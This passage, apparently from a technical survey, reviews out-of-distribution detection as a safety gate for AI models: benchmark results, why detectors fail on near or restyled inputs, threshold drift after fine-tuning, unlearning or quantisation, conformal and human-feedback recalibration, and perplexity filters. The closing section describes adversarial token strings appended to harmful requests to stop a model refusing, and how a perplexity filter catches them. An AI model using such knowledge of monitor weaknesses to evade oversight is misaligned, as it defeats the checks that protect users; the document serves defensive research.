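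Fort and colleagues then added a few labelled examples of the unfamiliar classes and trained a simple classifier on the features. One picture from each of CIFAR-10's ten classes raised the AUROC to 0.987, and ten from each raised it to 0.995. They also tried CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, without any further training. It reached 0.695 with only the names of the CIFAR-100 classes, and 0.947 with the names of the CIFAR-10 classes as well. Adding either examples or names requires the developer to know which unfamiliar classes will arrive.

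AUROCs were lower for bacterial DNA, where the familiar data were ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011 and the unfamiliar data were 60 classes discovered after 2016. Pretraining a transformer on DNA sequences raised the AUROC for Mahalanobis distance from 0.648 to 0.775, and adding 100 examples of each unfamiliar class raised it to 0.885. Without those examples, a gate that caught 95% of the new bacteria would have flagged 68% of the known ones.

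### Energy and other scores on near pictures

The image benchmark OpenOOD v1.5 reports near and far results separately. The table gives AUROCs from Zhang and colleagues for ordinary ResNets, without the large-scale pretraining used in 2021. For each CIFAR dataset, the near group is the other CIFAR dataset and Tiny ImageNet, and the far group is handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes.

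| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.803 | 0.778 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.912 | 0.809 | 0.798 | 0.759 | 0.895 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.802 | 0.824 | 0.711 | 0.902 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.587 | 0.694 | 0.554 | 0.743 |
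| Outlier exposure | 0.948 | 0.960 | 0.883 | 0.814 | not tested | not tested |

Energy beats softmax confidence on all three far groups, but the two scores are almost equal on the near groups. Energy can be clearly worse at a fixed threshold. According to *AOE* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, a gate that catches 95% of near pictures for CIFAR-10 would also flag 61.3% of ordinary pictures if it used energy and 48.2% if it used softmax confidence.

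The main tests in the 2020 energy paper could not have revealed this because they used only scenes, textures and house numbers. Zhang and colleagues classify most such datasets as far from the training data. They exclude the resized LSUN scenes because obvious artefacts make them too easy to detect.

"Near" pictures resemble the training data in content, but they are not always harder to detect. On CIFAR-100, softmax confidence and energy both do slightly better on the near group than on the far one. For ImageNet, the benchmark's developers sorted the collections into near and far by how well existing detectors did on them, so the gap between the two groups partly results from that sorting.

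Newer methods have often improved far detection more than near detection. ASH, which removes most of an image's features and strengthens the rest before computing the energy, raised the far AUROC on ImageNet from 0.895 to 0.957 but the near AUROC only from 0.759 to 0.782. One version of the detector in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) scored 0.939 on CIFAR-10's far group, higher than energy or nearest neighbours, but 0.852 on the near group, lower than both.

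Detectors have also improved somewhat on out-of-distribution images that closely resemble the training data. Scale, like ASH and ReAct, is a correction to the energy score, as *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Through the Lens of Neural Collapse* (2023) explains. *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that Scale reaches an AUROC of 0.854 on NINCO, a hand-picked set of such images for ImageNet, against 0.800 for softmax confidence.

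### Why a new class can land on an old one

A classifier can lose information that doesn't help separate its training classes. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on only three CIFAR-10 classes, aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and it classified 95% of test pictures correctly. Fur and four legs are enough to tell a cat from an aeroplane or a truck, so the network could do this without learning what distinguishes cats from dogs. When they tested it on pictures of dogs, the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of only 0.537.

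This loss of distinctions is often called feature collapse. Changing the score can't repair it, because energy, softmax confidence and Mahalanobis distance are all calculated from the same features. If two pictures have identical features, they get identical scores. More generally, for any gate that uses only the features,

recall − false alarm rate ≤ TV(P_in, P_out)

The total variation distance between the feature distributions of familiar and unfamiliar inputs limits how many unfamiliar inputs a gate can catch. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. If it is 0.3, a gate with a 1% false alarm rate can catch at most 31% of the unfamiliar inputs, whatever score it computes from those features.

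To estimate how much information was missing from larger models, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar pictures. A real detector would not have the unfamiliar ones to train on. The familiar pictures came from ImageNet and the unfamiliar ones from ImageNet-OOD, which contains other ImageNet-21k categories. Even with a very large model pretrained on internet-scale data, the AUROC was more than 0.05 below a perfect 1. They call this error irreducible, which is slightly too strong, since a classifier with curved boundaries might separate some of the remaining pictures.

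A detector may also fail when the features contain the information it needs. Mahalanobis distance uses all the directions in the feature space, including many unrelated to the difference between the two collections. When Li and colleagues kept only the most useful directions, its AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But they needed the unfamiliar pictures to find those directions, and the directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and on iNaturalist's nature photographs.

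Pretraining helps with feature collapse because a network that has learned thousands of categories needs to keep more distinctions. The network may also have seen the supposedly unfamiliar objects during pretraining. Li and colleagues found that models pretrained on ImageNet-21k had a much higher AUROC on ImageNet-OOD, while their accuracy on familiar pictures changed little. The 2021 results probably benefited in the same way, since ImageNet-21k contains many kinds of animals and vehicles.

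### Style and meaning in text

Text can be unfamiliar in its style, which Arora, Huang and He (2021) call background shift in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, or in its meaning, which they call semantic shift. For a classifier trained to judge whether film reviews are positive, restaurant reviews are a background shift because the vocabulary changes but "positive" and "negative" still apply. For a classifier trained to sort news articles into a few topics, an article on another topic is a semantic shift because none of the labels fits.

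"Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them" (Arora et al., 2021) compared likelihood scores, such as a language model's perplexity, with a classifier's confidence scores on 14 pairs of English datasets. Likelihood was consistently better at detecting background shifts, such as a change of genre, while confidence was better at detecting semantic shifts, such as the appearance of a new class. Both generally failed to detect examples from challenge datasets, which are designed to expose a classifier's weaknesses.

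A possible reason is that every token counts towards a language model's likelihood, while most tokens carry little information about the label. Suppose that a change of style makes each of 100 tokens less likely by 0.5 nats, while a change of topic makes only five tokens less likely, by 3 nats each. The change of style raises the negative log-likelihood by 50 nats, and the change of topic raises it by 15. A classifier tends to respond more to the change of topic, because its training rewards it for ignoring words that don't affect the label.

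The BART experiment described earlier fits this pattern. The SNLI examples pose the same task as the training data but come from image captions, so they are mainly a background shift, and the confidence scores missed nearly all of them. (For QNLI, where the task also changes, Li and colleagues' detailed results put the share accepted at 83% to 88%, lower than the 92% in their main text.)

A safety gate usually needs to detect changes in meaning. But a dangerous question in plain English may have the same style as thousands of harmless ones, and a chosen and a rejected answer to the same prompt can be just as similar. An unusual dialect or format is therefore likely to affect perplexity more than the content of a request does. Classifier confidence would be a better guide only if the classifier had been trained on labels that captured the relevant distinctions.

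### The "wrong questions" objection

Li and colleagues think that better scores won't solve these problems, because the scores answer a different question from the one a detector needs to answer. If a share α of incoming inputs is unfamiliar, Bayes' rule gives the odds that an input x is one of them:

P(OOD | x) / P(ID | x) = α p_out(x) / ((1 − α) p_in(x))

A model trained only on familiar data can at best estimate p_in, the density of familiar inputs, and provides no information about α or about p_out, the density of unfamiliar ones.

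A more accurate model of the familiar data is not always a better detector. In an example with two bell curves, familiar values have mean 0 and unfamiliar ones have mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. A likelihood score from the correct model of the familiar data flags values far from 0 in either direction and has an AUROC of 0.855. A badly wrong model, with its mean far below 0, ranks larger values as more unusual and has an AUROC of about 0.921. If the unfamiliar values had mean −2 instead, the wrong model's AUROC would be only 0.079. Choosing between the two models therefore requires some knowledge of the unfamiliar data.

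The same difficulty arises in deciding what counts as unfamiliar. Suppose a collection contains 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat, with equal numbers of dogs and cats, each spread evenly across their breeds. A model that learns the frequency of each breed will rate any dog as about 100 times less likely than any cat. That ranking is useless for detecting other species.

Li and colleagues also reject the common suggestion of measuring how much several trained models disagree. Disagreement reflects uncertainty about which model is right. It shrinks as the amount of familiar data grows and would disappear if that data were unlimited, even though unfamiliar objects would still exist.

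These arguments show that the usual scores have no general guarantee, but the scores can still be useful. AUROCs of around 0.9 on CIFAR-10 are far better than guessing. A developer could reasonably use such a score after testing it on the inputs that matter, but not by assuming that it detects unfamiliar inputs in general.

### When overlap makes detection unlearnable

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, ask when any algorithm could learn to detect unfamiliar inputs from familiar data alone. They call detection learnable if, given enough familiar data, the algorithm's error approaches the lowest possible for every case it might face. The error of a classifier h is

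R_α(h) = (1 − α) R_in(h) + α R_out(h)

where R_in is its error on familiar inputs, R_out is its error on unfamiliar ones, and α is again the unknown share of unfamiliar inputs.

Detection is learnable only if the lowest possible value of R_α equals the same weighted average of the lowest possible R_in and the lowest possible R_out. In effect, one classifier must be able to minimize both kinds of error at once. A classifier can avoid all errors on unfamiliar inputs by flagging everything, and may avoid all errors on familiar inputs by flagging nothing, but if familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap, it generally can't avoid both kinds of error.

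For example, suppose that one kind of picture makes up 10% of familiar inputs and 40% of unfamiliar ones. If 5% of all inputs are unfamiliar, accepting these pictures causes errors on 2% of inputs and flagging them causes errors on 9.5%, so the gate should accept them. If half of all inputs are unfamiliar, accepting them causes errors on 20% of inputs and flagging them causes errors on 5%, so the gate should flag them. The familiar training data are the same in both cases, so a designer can't use them to choose between the two rules.

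Fang and colleagues also prove that detection is not learnable if the unfamiliar inputs may come from any distribution. Detection can remain unlearnable even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap, because the available classifiers may be too simple to draw the necessary boundary. But it is learnable in some more restricted settings, such as when the set of possible inputs is finite, there is no overlap, and the network is large enough.

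In these theorems, the inputs themselves overlap, which is different from feature collapse. Dogs and cats look different, so a network with better features could separate them. But a van could belong to CIFAR-10's "automobile" class or CIFAR-100's "bus" class, and better features would not settle which. Text can overlap completely. A nurse and someone planning a poisoning might send exactly the same question about a lethal dose, and no score based on that question alone can tell them apart.

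### Training on examples of the unfamiliar

The most direct reply to these objections is to train the model on some unfamiliar data. Outlier exposure did this in the OpenOOD tests, using ImageNet categories that did not appear in the test collections. It raised the near AUROC from 0.880 to 0.948 for CIFAR-10 and from 0.803 to 0.883 for CIFAR-100, the best near results in the table. Part of the gain may arise because the outliers and the Tiny ImageNet test pictures both come from ImageNet. With a 200-class version of ImageNet as the familiar data, the near AUROC rose only from 0.833 to 0.848, and the far AUROC fell from 0.901 to 0.890.

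Li and colleagues tested how far such training generalises by adding an extra class for unfamiliar pictures. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, and used cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network put bottles and cans in that class, but not hamsters or mice, which are more like porcupines.

Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, measured the same problem on a larger scale. They left the image classifiers unchanged and fitted detectors to their features, using both familiar and unfamiliar pictures. The usual test trains a detector on one half of an unfamiliar dataset and evaluates it on the other half. Their stricter test trains it on several unfamiliar datasets and evaluates it on a different one. The table gives average AUROCs for a linear detector and, for comparison, a distance score that needs no unfamiliar examples.

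| Familiar data | No unfamiliar examples | Examples from the test dataset | Examples from other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.891 | 0.989 | 0.917 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.808 | 0.945 | 0.747 |

On ImageNet, about three quarters of the gain disappeared in the stricter test. On CIFAR-100, the detector did worse than it would have without training on outlier images. It had mostly learned to recognise particular datasets. The near-perfect results that Fort and colleagues reported in 2021 may have the same problem, because they took their outlier examples from the same ten classes they tested on.

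For a linear detector, Lee and Kang derive a formula for the loss:

loss = ‖Δ‖ (1 − cos θ)

Here Δ is the displacement from the average familiar features to the average features of the test dataset, and θ is the angle between Δ and the average displacement of the other unfamiliar datasets. The loss is measured in units of separation between the two groups, not AUROC. If all unfamiliar datasets lay in the same direction from the familiar data, θ would be 0 and the detector would lose nothing on a new one. Across the ImageNet models, the formula's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.973 with the measured losses.

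The loss was much smaller when the detector's input included how far a picture lay from the known classes but not which classes those were. Choosing a single constant with a separate validation dataset caused almost no loss. A developer can therefore use a few unfamiliar examples to adjust a simple score with little risk, but the results of a more flexible detector need checking on data from a source not used to train it.

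### Defining unfamiliarity by meaning

Another reply is to change the benchmarks. If all the familiar pictures come from one dataset and all the outliers from another, a model can separate them by resolution, colour or framing. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a benchmark designed to prevent this. The benchmark's unlabelled training pictures include both familiar and unfamiliar classes, and a cat from another dataset counts as familiar if cats are one of the classifier's classes, so a model has to separate the pictures by what they show.

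Peng and colleagues use energy to sort unlabelled pictures. Their method adds those with low energy to the familiar training data, uses those with high energy as outliers, and leaves out the rest. Energy has no fixed scale, so they set the two cut-offs from the range of energies of labelled familiar pictures. The sorting still depends on the energy being roughly right. If an unfamiliar picture that resembles the training data had low energy, the method would add it to that data under a wrong label.

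OpenOOD has a related test that adds blurred pictures, drawings and newly collected photographs of familiar classes to the in-distribution test data, so a detector should still accept a blurred picture of a dog if dogs are a familiar class. Zhang and colleagues report that this is a significant challenge for all current detectors, which tend to react to changes in style as well as in meaning.

Such benchmarks better match what a safety gate needs, because a harmless request in an unusual style should pass. They also require someone to decide in advance which differences matter. For pictures, a list of object classes does this fairly well, despite cases like the vans and buses, but a developer who wants to detect unforeseen kinds of harm has no such list.

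## Thresholds that stop meaning what they meant when they were set

A gate can pass every test before deployment and still fail later, because its threshold stays fixed while the distribution of scores changes. This calibration drift has two causes. The acceptable inputs can change, for example when a chatbot gains users who write in a different style, although any given input still gets the same score. The scored model can also change, because its developer fine-tunes it, removes data from it or compresses it, and then even the inputs used to set the threshold get new scores.

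### A shift of half a standard deviation

Suppose that the scores of acceptable inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A threshold λ of 1.645 then gives a 5% false alarm rate, and one of 2.326 gives 1%. If the mean score rises by d and the threshold stays where it is, the false alarm rate becomes

1 − Φ(λ − d)

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value.

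| Rise in the mean score | Threshold set for 5% | Threshold set for 1% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 1% |
| Half a standard deviation | 12.6% | 3.4% |
| One standard deviation | 26% | 9.2% |

The stricter threshold still causes fewer false alarms, but the shift increases its false alarm rate by a larger factor. In the earlier example of a million conversations, a shift of half a standard deviation would send reviewers about 34,000 harmless conversations instead of 10,000.

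The average rate can also hide a much larger change for one group. If a tenth of acceptable inputs come from new users whose scores average 2, the 1% threshold flags 37% of their inputs but only 4.6% of acceptable inputs overall. In an extreme case, Feng and colleagues' combined gate flagged nearly all harmless Swahili conversations.

An AUROC measured before deployment shows none of this. Suppose harmful inputs have a mean score of 2 and the same spread, so the AUROC is 0.92 and the 5% threshold catches 64% of them. If the mean for acceptable inputs rises by 0.5, the AUROC falls to 0.86, but the developer finds out only by measuring it again on the new inputs. If a model update instead lowers every score by 0.5, the threshold catches only 44% of harmful inputs, yet remeasuring still gives an AUROC of 0.92 because the ranking has not changed.

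### Familiar classes in new styles

Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested how detectors handle familiar classes in new styles. One of their classifiers was trained on MNIST's handwritten digits. The ordinary test counted only MNIST digits as acceptable, while the full-spectrum test also included digits from the USPS collection and house numbers from SVHN. Most of the experiments described so far treated house numbers as unfamiliar, but a digit classifier should accept them.

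The table gives AUROCs for detecting FashionMNIST's pictures of clothing. SEM is the researchers' own score.

| Score | Only MNIST digits acceptable | All three digit collections acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.994 | 0.397 |
| Energy | over 0.99 | 0.376 |
| Mahalanobis distance | over 0.99 | 0.604 |
| SEM | 0.950 | 0.802 |

Moving the threshold would not have made the older scores work. With softmax confidence, a threshold that accepted 95% of acceptable pictures let through 2.5% of the clothing pictures in the ordinary test and 99.9% in the full-spectrum test. The full-spectrum test is severe because more than three quarters of its acceptable pictures are in a new style, and performance would drop less at a gate whose inputs changed less.

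The ordinary test turned out to be solvable from style alone. The researchers took the means and standard deviations of the network's first-layer features, which mostly reflect a picture's style, and estimated how common each combination was among the training pictures. This separated clothing from MNIST digits with an AUROC of 0.999, using almost no information about what the pictures showed. SEM removes the influence of style by subtraction:

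SEM(x) = log p(final features) − log p(style)

High SEM scores mean the input is familiar. The subtraction is exact only if style and content are independent. SEM's average AUROC was still only 0.697 on the textures, objects and scenes in the same benchmark.

Another of their tests used a classifier trained to recognise COVID-19 in chest X-rays from one Spanish region. The acceptable group included X-rays from two other sources, and the unfamiliar group included CT scans. The energy detector's AUROC for the CT scans was 0.131, so it usually scored them as more familiar than the acceptable X-rays. There was no matching test without the outside X-rays, so it isn't clear how much they contributed to this failure.

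The drop was smaller on ImageNet. In OpenOOD's full-spectrum test, which adds restyled pictures of familiar classes, Zhang and colleagues found that the AUROC of softmax confidence fell from 0.760 to 0.608 on near-distribution pictures and from 0.852 to 0.723 on far ones. Most detectors lost more than 0.10 on the near-distribution pictures. If scores were normally distributed with equal spreads, softmax confidence's drop on those pictures would mean a shift of about 0.6 standard deviations, enough to raise a 5% false alarm rate to about 15%.

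Some of these extra alarms may be useful. The classifier's accuracy fell from 76.2% on ordinary ImageNet pictures to 54.4% when the test included restyled ones, so it would have mislabelled many of the pictures it was more likely to reject. Under the definitions in *ImageNet-OOD* (2023), a failure detector should reject the mislabelled pictures, but a new-class detector should accept them.

Training on more varied pictures helps somewhat. AugMix, which trains on altered versions of each picture, raised a score based on stored training features from 0.612 to 0.697 on the near group in the full-spectrum test.

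A change in the mix of tasks can have a similar effect on detectors that work on text. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, examined ReDeEP, which uses a language model's internal activations to detect answers that its source material does not support. Its AUROC was 0.73 on a benchmark of three tasks but only 0.40 to 0.64 on each task alone. In one task, 86% of answers contained unsupported statements, compared with about half in the other two. Flagging every answer from that task, and no others, gave an AUROC of 0.71. An operator whose traffic came from a single task would therefore have a weaker detector than the benchmark suggested.

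### Fine-tuning moves the reference points

Fine-tuning changes the features a detector uses to compute distances. Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, tested this with RoBERTa, a pretrained language model. Newsgroup posts were the familiar data, and the unfamiliar texts came from RTE, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Before fine-tuning, a Mahalanobis detector that accepted 95% of the posts accepted none of the RTE texts. After the model was fine-tuned to sort posts by topic, the detector accepted 24.8% of them with the best of three training methods. Detection worsened with further training, and under one method the AUROC fell from 0.955 after one pass through the data to 0.919 after ten.

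The pretrained model places all the newsgroup posts in one tight cluster, away from other kinds of text. Fine-tuning splits that cluster into smaller ones by topic, and unfamiliar texts can land in the gaps between them. After one pass of fine-tuning, the average angle between the centres of two topics had grown from 1.5° to 91°. The average angle between a post and its topic's centre had grown from 4.3° to 19.6°, so a threshold set on that angle before fine-tuning would probably flag most familiar posts afterwards.

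Fine-tuning had the opposite effect when the familiar and unfamiliar texts were different categories of news from the same dataset. The AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose from 0.550 to 0.877, because the model had learned to separate categories that it previously placed together. A developer therefore can't predict whether a gate will get better or worse just from knowing that the model will be fine-tuned.

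Uppaal and colleagues recomputed the centres and the threshold for each model, so the losses they report remain even after recalibration. Keeping the old settings would cause additional errors.

### Removing one class can bring back another

A developer may also need to remove data from a model, for example after a privacy request. If the data form a whole class, the detector should then treat that class as unfamiliar and still flag other unfamiliar pictures. *Don't Break the Boundary* (Peng, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested both requirements on a CIFAR-100 classifier.

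Gradient ascent, a common unlearning method, trains the model to do worse on the data it should forget. Using it to remove 20 classes barely changed accuracy on the remaining classes, which went from 73.9% to 73.8%. But with the threshold reset to accept 95% of familiar pictures, the average share of other unfamiliar pictures accepted rose from 41.0% to 56.8%, and the share for LSUN's scenes rose from 21.9% to 64.9%. A developer who checked only accuracy would have missed this. The paper's abstract calls the damage from such methods catastrophic, which is too strong for these results. Another common method, which retrains the model with random labels for the forgotten classes, left the average almost unchanged at 39.1%.

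Their own method applies the energy formula only to the retained classes, using logits that measure how well a picture's features fit each class. Training raises this energy for the forgotten pictures and keeps retained pictures close to their class centres. With 20 classes removed, 36.3% of other unfamiliar pictures got past the detector. The detector in these tests used Mahalanobis distance, so the results don't show how an energy threshold would have moved.

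A second removal could undo the first. The researchers removed ten classes by training a small add-on module, then trained the same module to remove ten more. Afterwards, 84.0% of pictures from the first ten classes passed as familiar, about as many as if nobody had removed them. Freezing the first module and training a separate one for the second removal, with a penalty for overlap between the two, lowered this to 42.1%. Developers who receive a series of removal requests therefore need to retest earlier removals after each new one.

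### Compression and new versions

Quantisation stores a model's numbers with less precision to save memory and computation. *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* (2025) examines its effect on models that process both images and text. Severe quantisation lowered the confidence scores of both familiar and unfamiliar inputs and made the two sets of scores overlap more. Milder 8-bit quantisation, which reduced accuracy by at most two percentage points, widened the gap between the two average scores from 1.29 to 1.53.

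The milder version separates the groups better, but the full-precision threshold may still be wrong for it. For the gap between the groups' averages to widen by 0.24, at least one average must have moved by 0.12 or more. An operator who kept that threshold could get more false alarms or more misses, depending on which group moved.

Accuracy on ordinary data is a poor warning sign here too. *Recti-Q* (2026) reports that 4-bit quantisation had a negligible effect on standard test accuracy but lowered one image model's accuracy on sketches by more than four percentage points. The paper measures classification rather than OOD scores, but it shows that compression can change a model's behaviour on unusual inputs even when standard test accuracy barely changes.

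Energy thresholds are especially hard to carry over to a new version of a model, because two classifiers can produce identical probabilities but different energies. The energy margins in *Distinguishable Deletion* also differ between models.

### Recalibration and conformal thresholds

If only the model has changed, the old reference inputs are still representative, so the developer can score them again with the new model and choose a new threshold. This restores the false alarm rate, though recall may be lower if the new model is worse at separating out-of-distribution inputs from acceptable ones. If the inputs have changed, the developer needs a recent sample of acceptable ones.

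Conformal prediction gives this procedure a guarantee. It compares a new input's score with those of n acceptable reference inputs and computes

p = (1 + number of reference scores at least as high) / (n + 1)

The gate flags the input if p is at most α, the chosen false alarm rate. If the new input is acceptable and comes from the same distribution as the n reference inputs, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 scores, so the chance of a false alarm is at most α. This holds for any score and any distribution. At α = 1%, the gate needs at least 99 reference inputs, because p can't be smaller than 1/(n + 1).

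The conformal guarantee holds on average over possible reference samples. With a sample the size of Feng and colleagues' 2,160 safe conversations, a threshold set for 1% would typically have an actual false alarm rate between about 0.6% and 1.4%. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that the guarantee covers only false alarms, and that catching outliers still depends on the score. Above all, the guarantee assumes that new acceptable inputs resemble the reference inputs. Drift breaks this assumption, so a conformal threshold needs fresh reference data as much as any other threshold does.

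### When recent traffic contains what the gate should catch

Recent traffic may include the harmful inputs that the gate exists to stop. Suppose a developer recalibrates the threshold on 1,000 recent inputs, 20 of which are harmful and score higher than all the rest. A threshold that flags the top 1% catches ten of the harmful inputs and accepts the other ten, although one that flags the top 2% would have caught all 20 with no false alarms. A gate that always flags the top 1% of recent traffic will also raise the same number of alarms during an attack as on a normal day.

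Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, measured this effect with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and six collections of unfamiliar pictures. They aimed for a 1% false alarm rate and mixed some unfamiliar pictures into the reference data. The table compares three ways of handling that contamination, with recall shown relative to using the contaminated data unchanged.

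| Unfamiliar share of reference data | False alarms, data used as they are | False alarms, top scores removed | False alarms, 50 top scores checked | Recall, 50 top scores checked | Recall, clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 1.17 times | 1.17 times |
| 3% | 0.5% | 2.7% | 1.0% | 1.52 times | 1.55 times |
| 5% | 0.4% | 3.6% | 0.8% | 1.79 times | 1.96 times |

With 5% of the reference set contaminated, the gate raised fewer than half the intended false alarms, but it would have caught almost twice as many unfamiliar pictures if the reference set had been clean. *Split Conformal Prediction under Data Contamination* (2024) reports that contamination can also make conformal methods too cautious when they produce ranges of likely answers. If the detector's score tends to be lower for contaminating inputs than for acceptable ones, contamination lowers the threshold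 instead, and false alarms rise above the target.

Simply deleting the highest scores before setting the threshold makes it too low, because this also deletes acceptable inputs that look unusual. In the table, false alarms rose to 3.6% even though the researchers deleted exactly as many pictures as there were contaminants. The error can build up if a gate repeatedly recalibrates on the traffic it accepted. Each new 1% threshold cuts another 1% of the remaining traffic, so the true false alarm rate would be about 2% after the second setting and 9.6% after the tenth, even if the traffic never changed.

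Having people check the 50 highest-scoring pictures and delete only the confirmed outliers repaired most of the damage. Checking 50 random pictures instead was useless at this target, because 50 reference pictures can't give a p-value below 1/51, or about 2%.

### Updating the threshold from human feedback

*Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak, 2024) uses expert labels to directly control the false positive rate, which it defines as the share of OOD inputs that the gate accepts. The target is at most 5%. Experts label every flagged input and a random 20% of accepted ones. Each OOD input found among the accepted ones counts five times, to account for the 80% that nobody checked.

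With the OOD score running upwards, the method chooses the highest threshold λ for which

estimated miss rate at λ + margin of error ≤ 5%

Experts review every input at first because the margin is too wide for any threshold to qualify. As the experts confirm more OOD inputs, the margin narrows and the threshold rises. The margin covers all thresholds and times at once, so checking the results continually doesn't weaken the guarantee. The experiments used a less cautious margin, with constants chosen by simulation, and the miss rate stayed at or below 5% when the data did not change.

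The feedback method limits how many harmful inputs are missed, while conformal calibration limits how many acceptable inputs are flagged. A change in the acceptable inputs doesn't alter the miss rate, so the feedback method keeps the same target threshold and the experts get more work. Recalibrating a conformal threshold on fresh reference data keeps the workload steady but can let more harmful inputs through.

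The feedback method is slow when harmful inputs are rare. In the simulations, experts reviewed every input until about 350 OOD ones had arrived. That took 1,770 inputs when 20% were OOD and 14,167 when 2.5% were. If only 100 in a million were harmful, people would have to review about 3.5 million inputs to reach the same count before the gate could accept anything on its own.

The guarantee also assumes that the kinds of OOD input stay the same. To handle changes, Vishwakarma and colleagues estimate the miss rate from a window of recent confirmed OOD inputs. If the estimate exceeds 5% by more than the margin of error, the system can discard the window and send everything to experts again. The system detected a change sooner with a window of 5,000 than with one of 10,000, but the smaller window's wider margin of error left experts with more acceptable inputs to review. Until the system detects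 the change, the miss rate can stay above the limit.

*ASAT* (2025) extends the approach by updating the score as well as the threshold. Its guarantee still requires stable OOD inputs and correct expert labels, and it covers new kinds of content, not changes in style or image quality. *CHILD* (2026), a method for medical images, caps the percentage of cases that physicians review. Its experiments use benchmark labels in place of physicians' answers, so they don't measure how reviewers' mistakes would affect the gate.

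## Refusing unusual prompts: perplexity filters and Trust the Typical

Perplexity was an early score for gating language models because a model already computes the probabilities needed to calculate it. It catches gibberish well but rarely catches a dangerous request written in ordinary English. *Trust The Typical* instead measures how far apart prompts are in meaning and reports much better results, though several of those results depend on the design of its tests.

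### Withholding summaries and translations

Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, studied models that turn one text into another. They wanted a model to withhold output that was likely to be poor, which they call selective generation. Their summarisation model was fine-tuned on BBC articles, and they tested it on news from other publishers, Reddit stories, and conversations.

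The natural OOD score was the perplexity of the model's own summary. If the model assigned low probability to the words it wrote, the article was probably unlike its training data. The table compares the AUROC of perplexity with those of two scores based on Mahalanobis distance.

| Unfamiliar texts | Perplexity | Mahalanobis distance | Relative Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 0.424 | 0.944 | 0.958 |
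| Articles from 38 publishers | 0.665 | 0.933 | 0.962 |
| Reddit stories | 0.909 | 0.985 | 0.998 |
| Forum discussions | 0.800 | 0.973 | 0.993 |
| Casual chats | 0.851 | 0.985 | 0.998 |

Perplexity made the CNN and Daily Mail articles look slightly more familiar than the BBC articles. One reason may be that the model often summarized CNN articles as "All images are copyrighted". A stock sentence like this is easy to predict word by word, so a useless summary can have a low perplexity.

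The two distance scores use the model's internal activations, averaged over the summary. The first measures how far that average lies from those of the training summaries. The relative version subtracts the distance to a broad background collection:

RMD(w) = MD(w) − MD₀(w)

Here w is the averaged activation, MD is its distance from the training summaries, and MD₀ is its distance from summaries the model wrote for general web text. The subtraction removes whatever is unusual by both standards, much as a likelihood ratio does for images.

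Perplexity did even worse for an English-to-French translation model, with AUROCs between 0.34 and 0.66 on nine collections. Relative distance, measured on the English input, scored between 0.80 and 0.97 on eight of them but only 0.389 on legal texts. Almost half the distinct words in the legal texts also appeared in the training data. The model translated these texts well, so accepting them did little harm.

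Perplexity was still useful for judging summaries of familiar articles. Ren and colleagues compared the scores with human ratings using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. On BBC articles, perplexity had a correlation of 0.256 and relative distance had 0.053. When three unfamiliar collections were added, perplexity had 0.300 and relative distance had 0.385. Adding each summary's percentile ranks on the two scores raised the correlation to 0.415. A gate using this sum withheld summaries of Reddit stories and chats first, and kept nearly all the BBC, CNN and Daily Mail summaries until it was withholding more than 30% of the total.

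Perplexity is still not a strong signal of quality in newer models. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) used it to spot wrong answers from two language models on three sets of reasoning questions, with an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.73. A score adapted from image detectors, which measures how close the model came to choosing a different token, reached 0.69 to 0.78.

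### A perplexity filter for prompts

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, applied perplexity to the user's prompt instead of the model's output. They were defending against an algorithm that searches for a string of tokens to add to a harmful request so that the model no longer refuses it. These strings usually look like gibberish. The filter flags a prompt of n tokens if

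−(1/n) Σ log p(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1}) ≥ T

The left side is the logarithm of the perplexity. A second version of the filter computes this logarithm for each stretch of ten tokens and flags the prompt if any of the values exceeds the threshold.

Jain and colleagues set T at the highest perplexity of any plain request in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, so the filter passed all of those requests by design. In tests on five language models, at most 1% of the prompts with machine-made strings got past the basic version, and none got past the version that checked ten-token stretches.

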